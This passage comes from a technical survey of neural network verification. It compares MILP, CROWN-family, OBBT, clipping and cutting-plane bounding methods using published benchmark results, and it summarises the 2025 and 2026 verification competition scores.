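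An exact bound from a MILP needs one certificate for each case in which the search ended. For s ≤ 2, there are three cases. When δ₁ = 0, for instance, we add a₁ ≤ 0, the second constraint above, half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1. When the constraints of a case contradict each other, we use a Farkas certificate, a set of multipliers with ηA = 0 and η·q < 0. Combining the constraints with these multipliers would imply that zero is less than a negative number. Gokavarapu proves that such a certificate needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* shows that the time to check either kind of certificate is proportional to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. A search with a million cases would still need a million certificates. Gokavarapu's worked examples have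 only one or two inputs, so they do not show how large the proofs would be for an image classifier.

Proof checkers are more developed for Marabou, an existing verifier that combines logical case analysis with linear programming. Marabou can produce proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker itself uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that has a formally verified core and uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

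CROWN bounds may be easier to certify than MILP bounds, because computing them involves no search. *Certified but Private* describes a system that proves CROWN bounds for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, while keeping the weights secret, and checks the proofs in ten seconds. The system works on a version of the network whose numbers are rounded to integers. None of these certificates covers the rounding in the network that a user runs, so the gap that Jia and Rinard exploited remains.

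### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

Running the network on random inputs from the box and recording each neuron's smallest and largest pre-activation gives narrow ranges much faster. These ranges can be narrower than the true ones but never wider, so they are not valid bounds, but we can estimate how often inputs fall outside them. With n samples, the probability that more than a fraction 1 − R of inputs give a pre-activation above a neuron's sampled maximum is at most Rⁿ. About 4,600 samples are therefore enough for 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs exceed that maximum.

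Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace CROWN's bounds on the hidden neurons with sampled ranges. The basic guarantee for these ranges allows rare exceptions and does not limit how far outside the range they can fall, so they add estimates from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. With a stated confidence of at least 99%, they certified perturbation sizes ε up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case methods. They present this as a complement to formal verification, for problems that verifiers leave undecided.

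A bound that fails on only a small fraction of random inputs can still exclude the inputs that matter most. For example, if a neuron adds up 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, its true maximum is 784, at one corner of the input box. In a random sample the inputs mostly cancel, so the largest sum among 10,000 samples would typically be about 60. Almost no random input exceeds 60, but a gradient-based attack would move directly to the corner. A MILP that used 60 as the neuron's upper bound would exclude that corner, even if it were a counterexample.

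## CROWN and other bounds measured inside the same mixed-integer verifier

Tighter bounds save time only if they shorten the search by more than the time it takes to compute them. On the four-neuron network, we can compare bounds by counting linear programs. The solver needs five to prove that y stays below 1 with interval bounds, and one with CROWN bounds (using slope 0). Exact bounds are the slowest choice if this is the only claim to prove, because they leave no search but take eight linear programs to compute: three to bound neurons 3 and 4, and five inside the MILP that proves neuron 4 is always off.

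Exact bounds do better when several claims share them. Suppose the next claim is that y stays below 0.3. The root bound with CROWN is 0.5, so the solver has to branch, and it needs seven linear programs if it splits on δ₄ first. The exact bounds imply that y is 0 everywhere, so the second claim needs no further work. Both methods have then used eight linear programs in total, and each further claim of this kind adds only to the CROWN total.

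Three studies from 2024 and 2025 measured this trade-off on larger networks by changing the bounds and keeping the rest of the MILP.

### Digit classifiers from the verification competition

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared five sets of bounds on a competition benchmark of 90 robustness problems. The networks are digit classifiers with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The comparison excludes five problems because auto_LiRPA returned errors when computing α-CROWN bounds for them. For each of the other 85, the verifier had 20 minutes to compute the bounds and find a proof or a counterexample with Gurobi.

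The interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds were computed on a single GPU. The two versions of OBBT solved MILPs on 512 processor threads, with a limit of 30 seconds per MILP. One version included all the earlier layers and the other only the last few of them (the rolling horizon). The table gives averages per problem, except for the two columns that count problems.

| Bounds | Unstable neurons | Interval width | Root bound | Problems settled | Problems timed out | Bounding (s) | Solving (s) |
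|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 48 | 3.5 | 708.6 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | −1,169 | 62 | 23 | 3.5 | 345.9 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | −578 | 61 | 24 | 4.9 | 340.7 |
| OBBT, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | −0.6 | 79 | 6 | 121.2 | 81.1 |
| OBBT, rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 | 5 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The program minimises a quantity that is negative only for a counterexample, so a root bound above zero would prove that no counterexample exists. The neuron counts apparently exclude the first hidden layer, where interval bounds are exact. Stable and unstable neurons total 756 per problem, which matches the networks' sizes only if that layer is excluded.

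Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN made the intervals 21 times narrower and halved both the number of unstable neurons and the number of time-outs. CROWN took no longer, probably because fixed overheads account for most of the 3.5 seconds. α-CROWN narrowed the intervals by another 44%, but the solver settled one fewer problem. The next large improvement came from OBBT, which left about a third as many unstable neurons as CROWN. Nearly all the neurons OBBT stabilised were always off (an average of 622, compared with 32 that were always on).

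The root bounds are harder to interpret because the rolling horizon gave slightly narrower intervals than full OBBT but a much worse average root bound. A few problems with very loose relaxations can dominate that average, so the number of settled problems is a better guide.

With the rolling horizon, the verifier solved three problems that had been difficult for leading complete verifiers. It solved one of them within five minutes, although no complete verifier from the competition had solved it.

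Time-outs also dominate the average times. If each counts as the full 1,200 seconds, which fits the reported figures, the problems that each method settled took an average of about 79 seconds with intervals, 34 with CROWN, 10 with α-CROWN, 126 with full OBBT and 90 with the rolling horizon. These averages cover different sets of problems, since OBBT also settled harder ones. Still, they are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' observation that the faster bounds settle more problems when time is short, and that OBBT overtakes them as the limit grows. A verifier could therefore try CROWN bounds first and compute tighter ones only for the problems that remain unsettled.

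OBBT's advantage also depends on the 512 threads. The rolling horizon took 90 seconds per problem, or up to 13 hours of processor time across all the threads. With 32 threads, the same work could take 24 minutes, longer than the time limit for the whole problem. The CROWN bounds needed one GPU for a few seconds.

### The largest error of a neural controller

Sosnin and Tsay, also in 2024, studied much smaller networks, trained to imitate a controller for a linear system with four state variables. The controller uses model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The networks had 60 ReLUs, arranged either in six layers of 10 ("deep") or one layer of 60 ("wide"). Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 networks of each kind and ran Gurobi for up to an hour per problem on a server, with up to 32 threads.

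The first task was to find the largest difference between the network's output and the original controller's. The table includes OBBT with ordinary linear programs, with tighter ones that divide each neuron's inputs into two or four groups, and with exact MILPs. The layer-by-layer version solves small problems that each include only one layer. "Width" is the average width of the bounds on the network's output. The solving times are averages over only the problems that every method solved.

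| Bounds | Deep: width | Deep: bounding (s) | Deep: solving (s) | Deep: solved | Wide: width | Wide: bounding (s) | Wide: solving (s) | Wide: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 130.3 | 0.04 | 1,238 | 67 | 32.6 | 0.0004 | 2,173 | 19 |
| CROWN | 51.6 | 0.02 | 1,099 | 66 | 30.8 | 0.05 | 2,051 | 19 |
| α-CROWN | 36.5 | 2.89 | 1,189 | 63 | 30.4 | 0.53 | 2,729 | 25 |
| LP | 33.4 | 0.67 | 1,081 | 67 | 30.4 | 0.31 | 1,795 | 23 |
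| LP, two groups | 27.6 | 2.10 | 1,017 | 69 | 29.0 | 1.12 | 1,803 | 24 |
| LP, four groups | 26.5 | 3.35 | 982 | 68 | 28.8 | 2.04 | 1,816 | 24 |
| Layer by layer | 33.1 | 1.22 | 936 | 68 | – | – | – | – |
| MILP | 22.8 | 5.47 | 885 | 73 | 28.8 | 0.26 | 1,820 | 25 |

On the deep networks, CROWN's output bounds were less than half as wide as the interval bounds, but the solver finished one fewer problem with CROWN than with intervals. With the even tighter α-CROWN bounds, it finished four fewer than with intervals. Only the exact bounds clearly helped, and with them the solver finished 73 problems.

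The results on the wide networks suggest how much the measurements vary by chance. α-CROWN and the LP gave output bounds of the same average width, 30.35, so both probably started from the same box of inputs. Their bounds on the single hidden layer would then also be the same, because every method here is exact on a first layer over a box. The two sets of MILPs would therefore be nearly identical, but the average solving time was 52% longer with the α-CROWN bounds. Differences of a few problems in the columns for deep networks are thus weak evidence for or against any method.

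Although much of the difficulty comes from encoding the original controller, Sosnin and Tsay recommend the tightest bounds for this task. Even the exact bounds took less than six seconds to compute on average, compared with average solving times of more than 14 minutes.

### Reachable states over four time steps

The second task was to bound the states that the system can reach after four steps. The MILP contains four copies of the network, linked by the linear equations of motion. It does not include the original controller. Sosnin and Tsay treat the chain as one network and compute bounds for all its neurons. They then maximise the final state in one random direction. The relaxation gap in the table is the percentage difference between the root bound and the true maximum.

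| Bounds | Deep: gap (%) | Deep: bounding (s) | Deep: solving (s) | Deep: solved | Wide: gap (%) | Wide: bounding (s) | Wide: solving (s) | Wide: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424 | 0.03 | 996 | 76 | 15,089 | 0.03 | 62.6 | 100 |
| CROWN | 463,992 | 1.35 | 933 | 73 | 850 | 0.53 | 75.8 | 100 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302 | 65.2 | 572 | 82 | 338 | 4.01 | 49.7 | 100 |
| LP | 5,016 | 9.36 | 423 | 86 | 293 | 3.57 | 43.6 | 100 |
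| LP, two groups | 4,168 | 38.1 | 345 | 86 | 236 | 16.2 | 32.6 | 100 |
| LP, four groups | 3,134 | 85.2 | 272 | 96 | 195 | 36.4 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Layer by layer | 66,960 | 1.65 | 809 | 76 | 12,927 | 0.52 | 65.0 | 100 |
| MILP | 40 | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 | 25 | 431 | 7.8 | 100 |

Tighter bounds helped much more on this task, although CROWN's did not. On the deep networks, the solver finished 73 problems with CROWN bounds and 76 with interval bounds. On the wide networks, solving took 21% longer with CROWN than with intervals, even though CROWN's relaxation gap was 18 times smaller. The wide-network comparison covers all 100 networks, so easier problems cannot have skewed it. But α-CROWN reduced solving time on both kinds of network.

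Computing α-CROWN bounds took longer than solving the linear programs in all four comparisons, and seven times as long on the deep networks over four steps. α-CROWN also gave looser bounds on the deep networks, because 20 tuning steps were too few to reach the best slopes. The chain has 240 ReLUs, so there are only about 480 small linear programs to solve, and each took about 0.02 seconds on average. Sosnin and Tsay found that a GPU made little difference to α-CROWN on networks this small and could slow it down. On Zhao and colleagues' larger classifiers, tuning on a GPU added only 1.4 seconds to the bounding time. Whether α-CROWN is faster than linear programs therefore depends on whether the network is large enough to make good use of a GPU.

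### From MaxSens to CROWN in a verifier of nonlinear systems

Akinwande and colleagues made a more limited change in 2025, replacing the MaxSens neuron bounds in their verifier with CROWN bounds. The verifier follows a neural controller and a nonlinear physical system through time, using MILPs solved with Gurobi. They ran the experiments on an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X desktop processor.

One benchmark is a cart with four state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. For each of 20 time steps, the verifier finds the smallest and largest value of every state variable, which requires solving 160 MILPs in total. CROWN reduced the number of ReLUs that needed a binary variable from 126 to 53. In the other benchmark, a simple car whose controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the number stayed at 5 and using CROWN had a negligible effect on running time.

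Both methods gave a final set of states with the same volume on each benchmark, as expected, because the encoding is exact for any valid bounds.

For the cart, Akinwande and colleagues report a 13% reduction in running time. The times in their other experiments imply a smaller reduction of 7.5%, from 561.6 seconds for the original version to 519.6 with CROWN. By either figure, removing 58% of the network's binary variables reduced running time by a much smaller percentage.

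One reason is that the MILP also uses binary variables for the piecewise-linear surfaces that enclose the equations of motion. A more compact encoding of these surfaces reduced the cart's time from 519.6 to 354.4 seconds, a larger reduction than CROWN had given, and the car's time from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds.

The relaxation of the remaining ReLUs also affects the time. Akinwande and colleagues added 100 of the whole-input inequalities, which bound a neuron's output using each of its inputs separately. They chose the first ones in a fixed order rather than the most violated. On the cart, this reduced the time from 519.6 to 304.8 seconds, with CROWN bounds in both cases. On the car, where few neurons were unstable, the extra constraints increased the time to 2,285 seconds.

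A controller's weights can affect running time more than any of these changes. Akinwande and colleagues trained another controller for the cart with the same architecture, using examples from model predictive control. Their original verifier, without CROWN, finished in 2 seconds on this controller instead of 562. A gain measured on one controller, such as the 7.5% or 13% above, may therefore not carry over to another.

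*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a later paper from part of the same group, replaces the MILP with a verifier that does its own branching and bounds each case with CROWN-type methods on a GPU. The new verifier took 0.7 seconds on the cart and 79 on the car, compared with 562 and 3,941 for the MILP verifier. Those MILP times match the original version with MaxSens, before any of the improvements above. The new verifier also changes the search and the treatment of the equations of motion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounds.

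### Bounds that use the structure of the problem

Facts about the particular problem can also tighten a fast method's bounds. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses them for graph neural networks, where each node adds up weighted values from its neighbours. An attacker may add or remove a limited number of links. Plain interval arithmetic ignores this limit, so its lower bound includes every node that could make the sum smaller, whether or not it is a neighbour.

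Hojny and colleagues instead start from the node's actual neighbours and make the changes that lower the sum most, up to the limit. For example, suppose a node has three neighbours, each of 100 nodes can contribute −1 at worst, and the attacker can change two links. The plain lower bound is −100, but the new one is −5. Finding the worst changes requires little more than sorting the nodes by their effect.

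Recomputing the bounds during the search can also tighten them, because the attacker has fewer changes left to make once the solver has fixed some links. With these methods, the open-source solver SCIP solved 266 more graph-classification problems. On robust instances, SCIP had taken about ten times as long as the commercial solver Gurobi, and the new bounds reduced this to about three times.

### How the gain from CROWN depends on depth

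CROWN's bounds on hidden neurons are tighter than interval bounds only from the second hidden layer onward, which explains why CROWN removed no binary variables from the car's one-layer controller. Similarly, in Sosnin and Tsay's first task, CROWN's output bounds were 95% as wide as the interval bounds on the networks with one hidden layer, and 40% as wide on those with six.

But the relative gain does not keep growing with depth. Over four time steps, the wide networks form a chain with 4 hidden layers, and the deep networks form one with 24. Both chains have 240 ReLUs. CROWN's relaxation gap was 6% of the interval gap on the shorter chain but 21% on the longer one. CROWN's overestimates also build up from layer to layer, so on a very deep network its bounds can be much tighter than interval bounds and still too loose to help the solver.

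Sosnin and Tsay also plotted the bounds on the system's state over three time steps. A well-trained controller steers the system towards its target, so the true range of states should shrink at each step. Only the exact bounds shrank, while the others grew exponentially, although the tighter ones grew much more slowly than the interval bounds.

Zhao and colleagues' results cannot settle how the gain changes with depth, because they average over networks with two, four and six hidden layers.

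### When slower bounds repay their cost

For the four-step task, we can calculate when tighter bounds are worth computing. Each maximisation bounds the reachable states in one direction, so enclosing them closely takes many maximisations. The neuron bounds are the same for every direction, so a verifier computes them once. The total time for m directions is the bounding time plus m times the solving time per direction. The table applies this formula to Sosnin and Tsay's average times.

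| Bounds | Deep, 1 direction (s) | Deep, 4 directions (s) | Deep, 20 directions (s) | Wide, 1 direction (s) | Wide, 4 directions (s) | Wide, 20 directions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 996 | 3,985 | 19,925 | 63 | 250 | 1,251 |
| CROWN | 935 | 3,735 | 18,670 | 76 | 304 | 1,517 |
| α-CROWN | 637 | 2,352 | 11,500 | 54 | 203 | 998 |
| LP | 433 | 1,702 | 8,472 | 47 | 178 | 876 |
| LP, two groups | 383 | 1,418 | 6,936 | 49 | 147 | 669 |
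| LP, four groups | 357 | 1,171 | 5,516 | 66 | 155 | 628 |
| MILP | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,240 | 439 | 463 | 587 |

For a single direction, exact bounds are the slowest choice on both kinds of network. They become the fastest at four directions on the deep networks and at 19 on the wide networks, where the MILPs are easier to solve.

The calculation understates the benefit of tight bounds on the deep networks, because the average solving times include only problems that every method solved. After an hour, 24 of the 100 problems were still unsolved with interval bounds, compared with none with exact bounds. Exact bounding also completes part of the final task in advance by finding the smallest and largest value of each state variable at the last step. If the user needs only a box around the reachable states, these values already define it.

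Robustness problems offer fewer chances to reuse bounds. Each digit image has its own box of allowed inputs, so its bounds can be used in at most nine MILPs, one for each wrong label. Bounds over a box large enough for several images would be much looser.

Running CROWN before OBBT could make exact bounds quicker to compute. Zhao and colleagues started OBBT from interval bounds, which left an average of 634 neurons unstable. CROWN bounds would have left 302, so the solver could have skipped more than half of those neurons. The remaining neurons would also have had tighter starting bounds, which should make their MILPs easier to solve. Sosnin and Tsay recommend this kind of combination but tested each method separately.

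## CROWN bounds in verifiers that do their own branching

The verifiers compared so far compute bounds on the hidden neurons and then leave the branching to a MILP solver such as Gurobi. α,β-CROWN usually runs its own branch and bound, and bounds each case with a version of CROWN called β-CROWN. The bounds on the hidden neurons still matter, because they determine the lines that relax each unstable ReLU. Methods for tightening these bounds during the search are more recent.

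### Adding a split to the backward pass

Once a verifier has split a neuron into an on case (z ≥ 0) and an off case (z ≤ 0), CROWN can treat the neuron as stable in each. But plain CROWN still takes the worst value over the whole input box, including inputs that don't belong to that case.

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for the split with a multiplier β ≥ 0. When it computes an upper bound, it adds βz to the expression if the neuron is on and subtracts βz if the neuron is off. Either change can only raise the expression on inputs that belong to the case, so the bound is valid for every β ≥ 0. In the backward pass, the change only shifts the coefficient of z, so a pass takes about as long as in CROWN. β-CROWN tunes the multipliers by gradient steps, together with the slopes.

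For example, take the looser intervals for the four-neuron network, [−3, 1] for z₃ and [−2.5, 1.5] for z₄, and consider the case where neuron 4 is off. Then y = a₃ ≤ (z₃ + 3)/4 = s/4. CROWN's upper bound on s is 3, so without a multiplier y is at most 0.75. Subtracting βz₄ = β(s − 2.5) gives

y ≤ (0.25 − β)s + 2.5β.

With β = 0.1 the bound is 0.7. With β = 0.25 the terms in s cancel and the bound is 0.625, the maximum that the LP relaxation gave for this case. Wang and colleagues proved that α-CROWN can match a linear program with the same hidden bounds. Their result thus extends to split cases, given the best slopes and multipliers.

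The multipliers also show when a case contains no inputs. If neuron 3 is on and neuron 4 is off, s must be at least 3 and at most 2.5, which is impossible. With multipliers β for neuron 3 and 1 + β for neuron 4, the upper bound on y becomes −0.5(1 + β). This bound falls without limit as β grows, which proves that the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions, so a verifier that combines it with branching needs an LP solver to be complete, while one that uses β-CROWN does not.

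### Many approximate bounds instead of exact linear programs

A MILP solver normally solves a linear program at each node of the search. β-CROWN instead takes a few gradient steps and may stop before its bound is as tight as the LP's, which can lead to extra splits, but it can bound many cases in one batch on a GPU. When α,β-CROWN splits the input box instead of the neurons, it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

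In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 100 problems per network and a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives average times and numbers of branches for two of the three networks. The second and fourth methods use the same rule to choose which neurons to split, based on an estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. The last method starts by testing a few promising splits with fast bounds. Xu and colleagues' verifier uses CROWN-type bounds without split constraints.

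| Method | Base: time (s) | Base: branches | Base: timed out | Deep: time (s) | Deep: branches | Deep: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet, a MILP-based verifier | 2,850 | – | 68% | 2,302 | – | 40% |
| Linear program at each node | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 401 | 39% |
| Xu and colleagues' verifier | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, same splitting rule as the LP method | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 | 205 | 0% |
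| β-CROWN, tested splits | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 | 41 | 0% |

On the base network, the LP method processed about 0.4 branches per second, while β-CROWN processed about 2,250 with the same splitting rule. β-CROWN used 500 times as many branches but still finished ten times faster on average. On the deep network, β-CROWN used fewer branches than the LP method, even though the LP method did not finish 39% of its searches.

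The exact ratios are uncertain because the other methods' results come from their own developers, who used different hardware. MIPplanet is also a weak representative of MILP verification, since it picks neurons to split at random. The comparison therefore shows that fast bounds have an advantage over linear programs within a specialised search, but it does not show that they have one over Gurobi with tight neuron bounds.

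Splitting can also make up for a loose initial relaxation. On a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, CROWN alone verified 1% of 200 test images and β-CROWN verified 70.5%, averaging 21 seconds per image. A verifier based on semidefinite programming reached 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. No verifier could exceed 76.5%, because attacks succeeded on the remaining images.

### Why the hidden bounds usually stay fixed

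A split can tighten the bounds of other hidden neurons, but only if the verifier recomputes them. In the example, fixing neuron 1 as off and recomputing the bounds makes both second-layer neurons stable, which proves the claim at once. If the verifier keeps the old intervals, s is at most 2 and the bound is only y ≤ 0.625s ≤ 1.25, so it has to split again.

β-CROWN can recompute these bounds, but a network usually has far more hidden neurons than outputs, and each needs its own backward pass. *Clip-and-Verify* gives an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per case, which is far too slow for a search with hundreds of thousands of cases. Most implementations therefore compute the hidden bounds once, for instance with α-CROWN, and afterwards tighten only the bound on the output.

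The quality of the initial bounds thus affects every node, as it does in a MILP. A MILP solver can partly compensate for loose initial bounds because it propagates bounds through individual constraints as it branches.

### Clipping the input box

*Clip-and-Verify* tightens the hidden bounds without new backward passes. For each hidden neuron, CROWN has already computed linear upper and lower bounds in terms of the network's inputs. The method stores these expressions and evaluates them again over a smaller set of inputs. In the example above, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

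The smaller set comes from linear constraints that the search already produces. If a split requires a neuron to be on, the verifier can discard every input where the stored upper expression for the neuron's pre-activation is negative. The linear bound on the output gives another constraint, because the verifier can also discard every input for which that bound already proves the property.

The faster version, relaxed clipping, uses the constraints to shrink the input box. In the four-neuron network with the looser intervals, CROWN gives y ≤ 0.625(x₁ + 2). Any counterexample to the claim that y stays below 1 must satisfy 0.625(x₁ + 2) ≥ 1, so x₁ must be at least −0.4. Over the smaller box, the lower bounds on z₁ and z₂ rise from −2 to −1.4. A new backward pass from the output with these bounds lowers the upper bound on y from 1.875 to 1.76. The claim is still unproved, but the verifier can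 now clip the box again, to x₁ ≥ −0.04.

For one constraint, a simple formula gives the smallest box containing the remaining inputs. With several, the method applies the formula to each constraint separately and keeps the tightest limit on each input.

Sometimes a constraint removes half the inputs without shrinking the box at all. The split z₁ ≤ 0 requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, but each input can still range from −1 to 1. Complete clipping handles this by using the constraint directly when it bounds a neuron. Suppose the first layer had another neuron with pre-activation x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is at most 1.5 over the square. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) and maximising over the square gives the bound

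|1 − β| + |0.5 − β|.

The bound is 1.5 at β = 0. At β = 0.5 it is 0.5, the exact maximum for the case. The bound is piecewise linear in β, with kinks where a coefficient reaches zero, so the method can find the best multiplier by sorting the kinks. With several constraints, it tunes one multiplier at a time. A round of tuning took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi, limited to ten solver iterations, took 2.47 seconds and gave about equally accurate bounds.

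Complete clipping still takes time for each neuron, so in large networks the verifier applies it only to the neurons that seem most important for the output bound. The table shows the effect on three competition benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input box. The last column of each group uses both kinds of clipping. Times are totals over the verified problems.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time (s), no clipping | Time (s), relaxed | Time (s), complete |
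|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 99 | 84 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 151 | 169 |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always led to the fewest cases, but it was the fastest only on the first benchmark, where it removed 96% of the cases and saved 27% of the time. On the last benchmark, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time. Tightening bounds during the search thus involves the same trade-off as running OBBT before the search.

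The number of verified problems rose by only one across these benchmarks. The gain was clearer on a harder problem, proving the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN finished in 29 hours with complete clipping, but failed to finish within three days with relaxed clipping or no clipping.

### Using the output condition for hidden neurons

INVPROP, another extension of CROWN, adds the output condition, with a multiplier, to the backward pass that bounds a hidden neuron. The resulting bound holds only for inputs that could be counterexamples, which are the only ones the verifier still has to rule out.

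In the example, a counterexample needs y ≥ 1, so adding γ(1 − y) to s cannot increase it for any γ ≥ 0. With the looser intervals, y ≤ 0.625s, and therefore

s ≥ s + γ(1 − y) ≥ (1 − 0.625γ)s + γ.

Setting γ = 1.6 cancels the terms in s and leaves s ≥ 1.6. OBBT gave the same bound from the same condition, but this calculation doesn't need an LP solver. Repeating the procedure with the tighter intervals proves the claim without branching, as it did with linear programs.

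This takes more work than an ordinary CROWN bound because bounding a neuron in the second layer requires a backward pass that starts at the output and includes the layers after that neuron. The relaxations of those layers depend on bounds that the method is meant to tighten, so it may need several rounds.

### Cutting planes from a MILP solver

MILP solvers also tighten their relaxations with cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that every solution of the MILP satisfies but some solutions of its LP relaxation violate. To use cuts in bound propagation, GCP-CROWN runs a MILP solver on the verification problem, collects the cuts it generates, and adds each one to the backward pass with its own multiplier. The GPU then computes the bounds, so the MILP solver doesn't have to finish its search.

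The solver still has to process the whole MILP. On large networks, it may return no cuts before the time limit, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. Their method, BICCOS, derives cuts from the verifier's own search instead.

Whenever the verifier proves the property for some case, no counterexample can have that combination of neuron states. If P is the set of neurons that are on in the case and N the set that are off, every counterexample satisfies

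Σ δᵢ (over P) − Σ δᵢ (over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. An ordinary search uses a proved case only to close one branch, but this cut applies everywhere in the search.

Suppose the verifier splits the example first on neuron 3 and then on neuron 4, again with the looser intervals. It proves the claim for the case where both are off, which gives the cut δ₃ + δ₄ ≥ 1. BICCOS then tries to strengthen the cut by dropping neurons that the proof didn't need. With neuron 4 off, y is at most 0.625 whether neuron 3 is on or off, so the cut becomes δ₄ ≥ 1. In the branch where neuron 3 is on, the new cut fixes neuron 4 as on and lowers the bound on y from 1.125 to 0.5. The verifier can close that branch without splitting it. BICCOS also runs several shallow searches before the main one, to collect cuts early.

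*Clip-and-Verify* compared these additions on the same hardware. The table gives the percentage of problems each combination verified. The first three rows are small convolutional networks, "oval22" is a competition benchmark of CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the last two rows are much larger networks.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
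|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

BICCOS's cuts helped more than tighter hidden bounds on the smaller networks, while clipping helped more on the two large ones, though by only a few problems out of 200. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each verified 25 of the 30 problems in oval22, but GCP-CROWN took twice as long per verified problem (64 seconds compared with 32).

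### MILP solves for small networks

α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP solver on smaller networks, in two ways. One is to compute the hidden bounds with α-CROWN, build the usual MILP and let Gurobi do the branching. The other is to use MILPs for some of the hidden bounds and then branch with β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues did this in 2021 for four digit classifiers with five or eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons. They spent up to 80% of the time budget on the MILPs and found that the tighter bounds were worth it.

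With these bounds, β-CROWN verified 69.9% of the images on the smallest of the four networks, compared with 51.0% for PRIMA, the best multi-neuron relaxation they tested. They did not report results without the MILP bounds, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those bounds.

### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition runs all tools on machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get proportionally fewer. The table gives total scores for the main track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum rose from 1,600 to 2,400. The 2025 scores come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and use its stricter rule for accepting counterexamples. The 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues. "Proofs" counts the problems for which a tool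 reported that the property holds.

| Tool | Main approach | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Proofs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CROWN-type bounds with branching, cuts, some MILPs | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets, MILPs, branching | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branching | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical case analysis with fast bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 |
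| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with branching | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 |
| Bright | CROWN-type bounds with branching | – | 1,000.5 | 1,026 |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes | – | 984.5 | 632 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without branching | – | 665.3 | 544 |
| ACT | Abstract bounds with branching | – | 650.3 | 799 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 489.3 | 683 |
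| SobolBox | Sampling and local search | 593.3 | 450.8 | 204 |
| Agate | Intervals with branching on the inputs | – | 0 | 254 |

SobolBox's "proofs" are not sound, because they rest on sampled output ranges.

α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and also had the best score on all six benchmarks of a second track. Vibecheck came within 3% of its score in the main track, with no recorded incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Both leading tools combine fast bounds with branching on a GPU, and both also use MILPs. No tool in the table relies mainly on a MILP solver.

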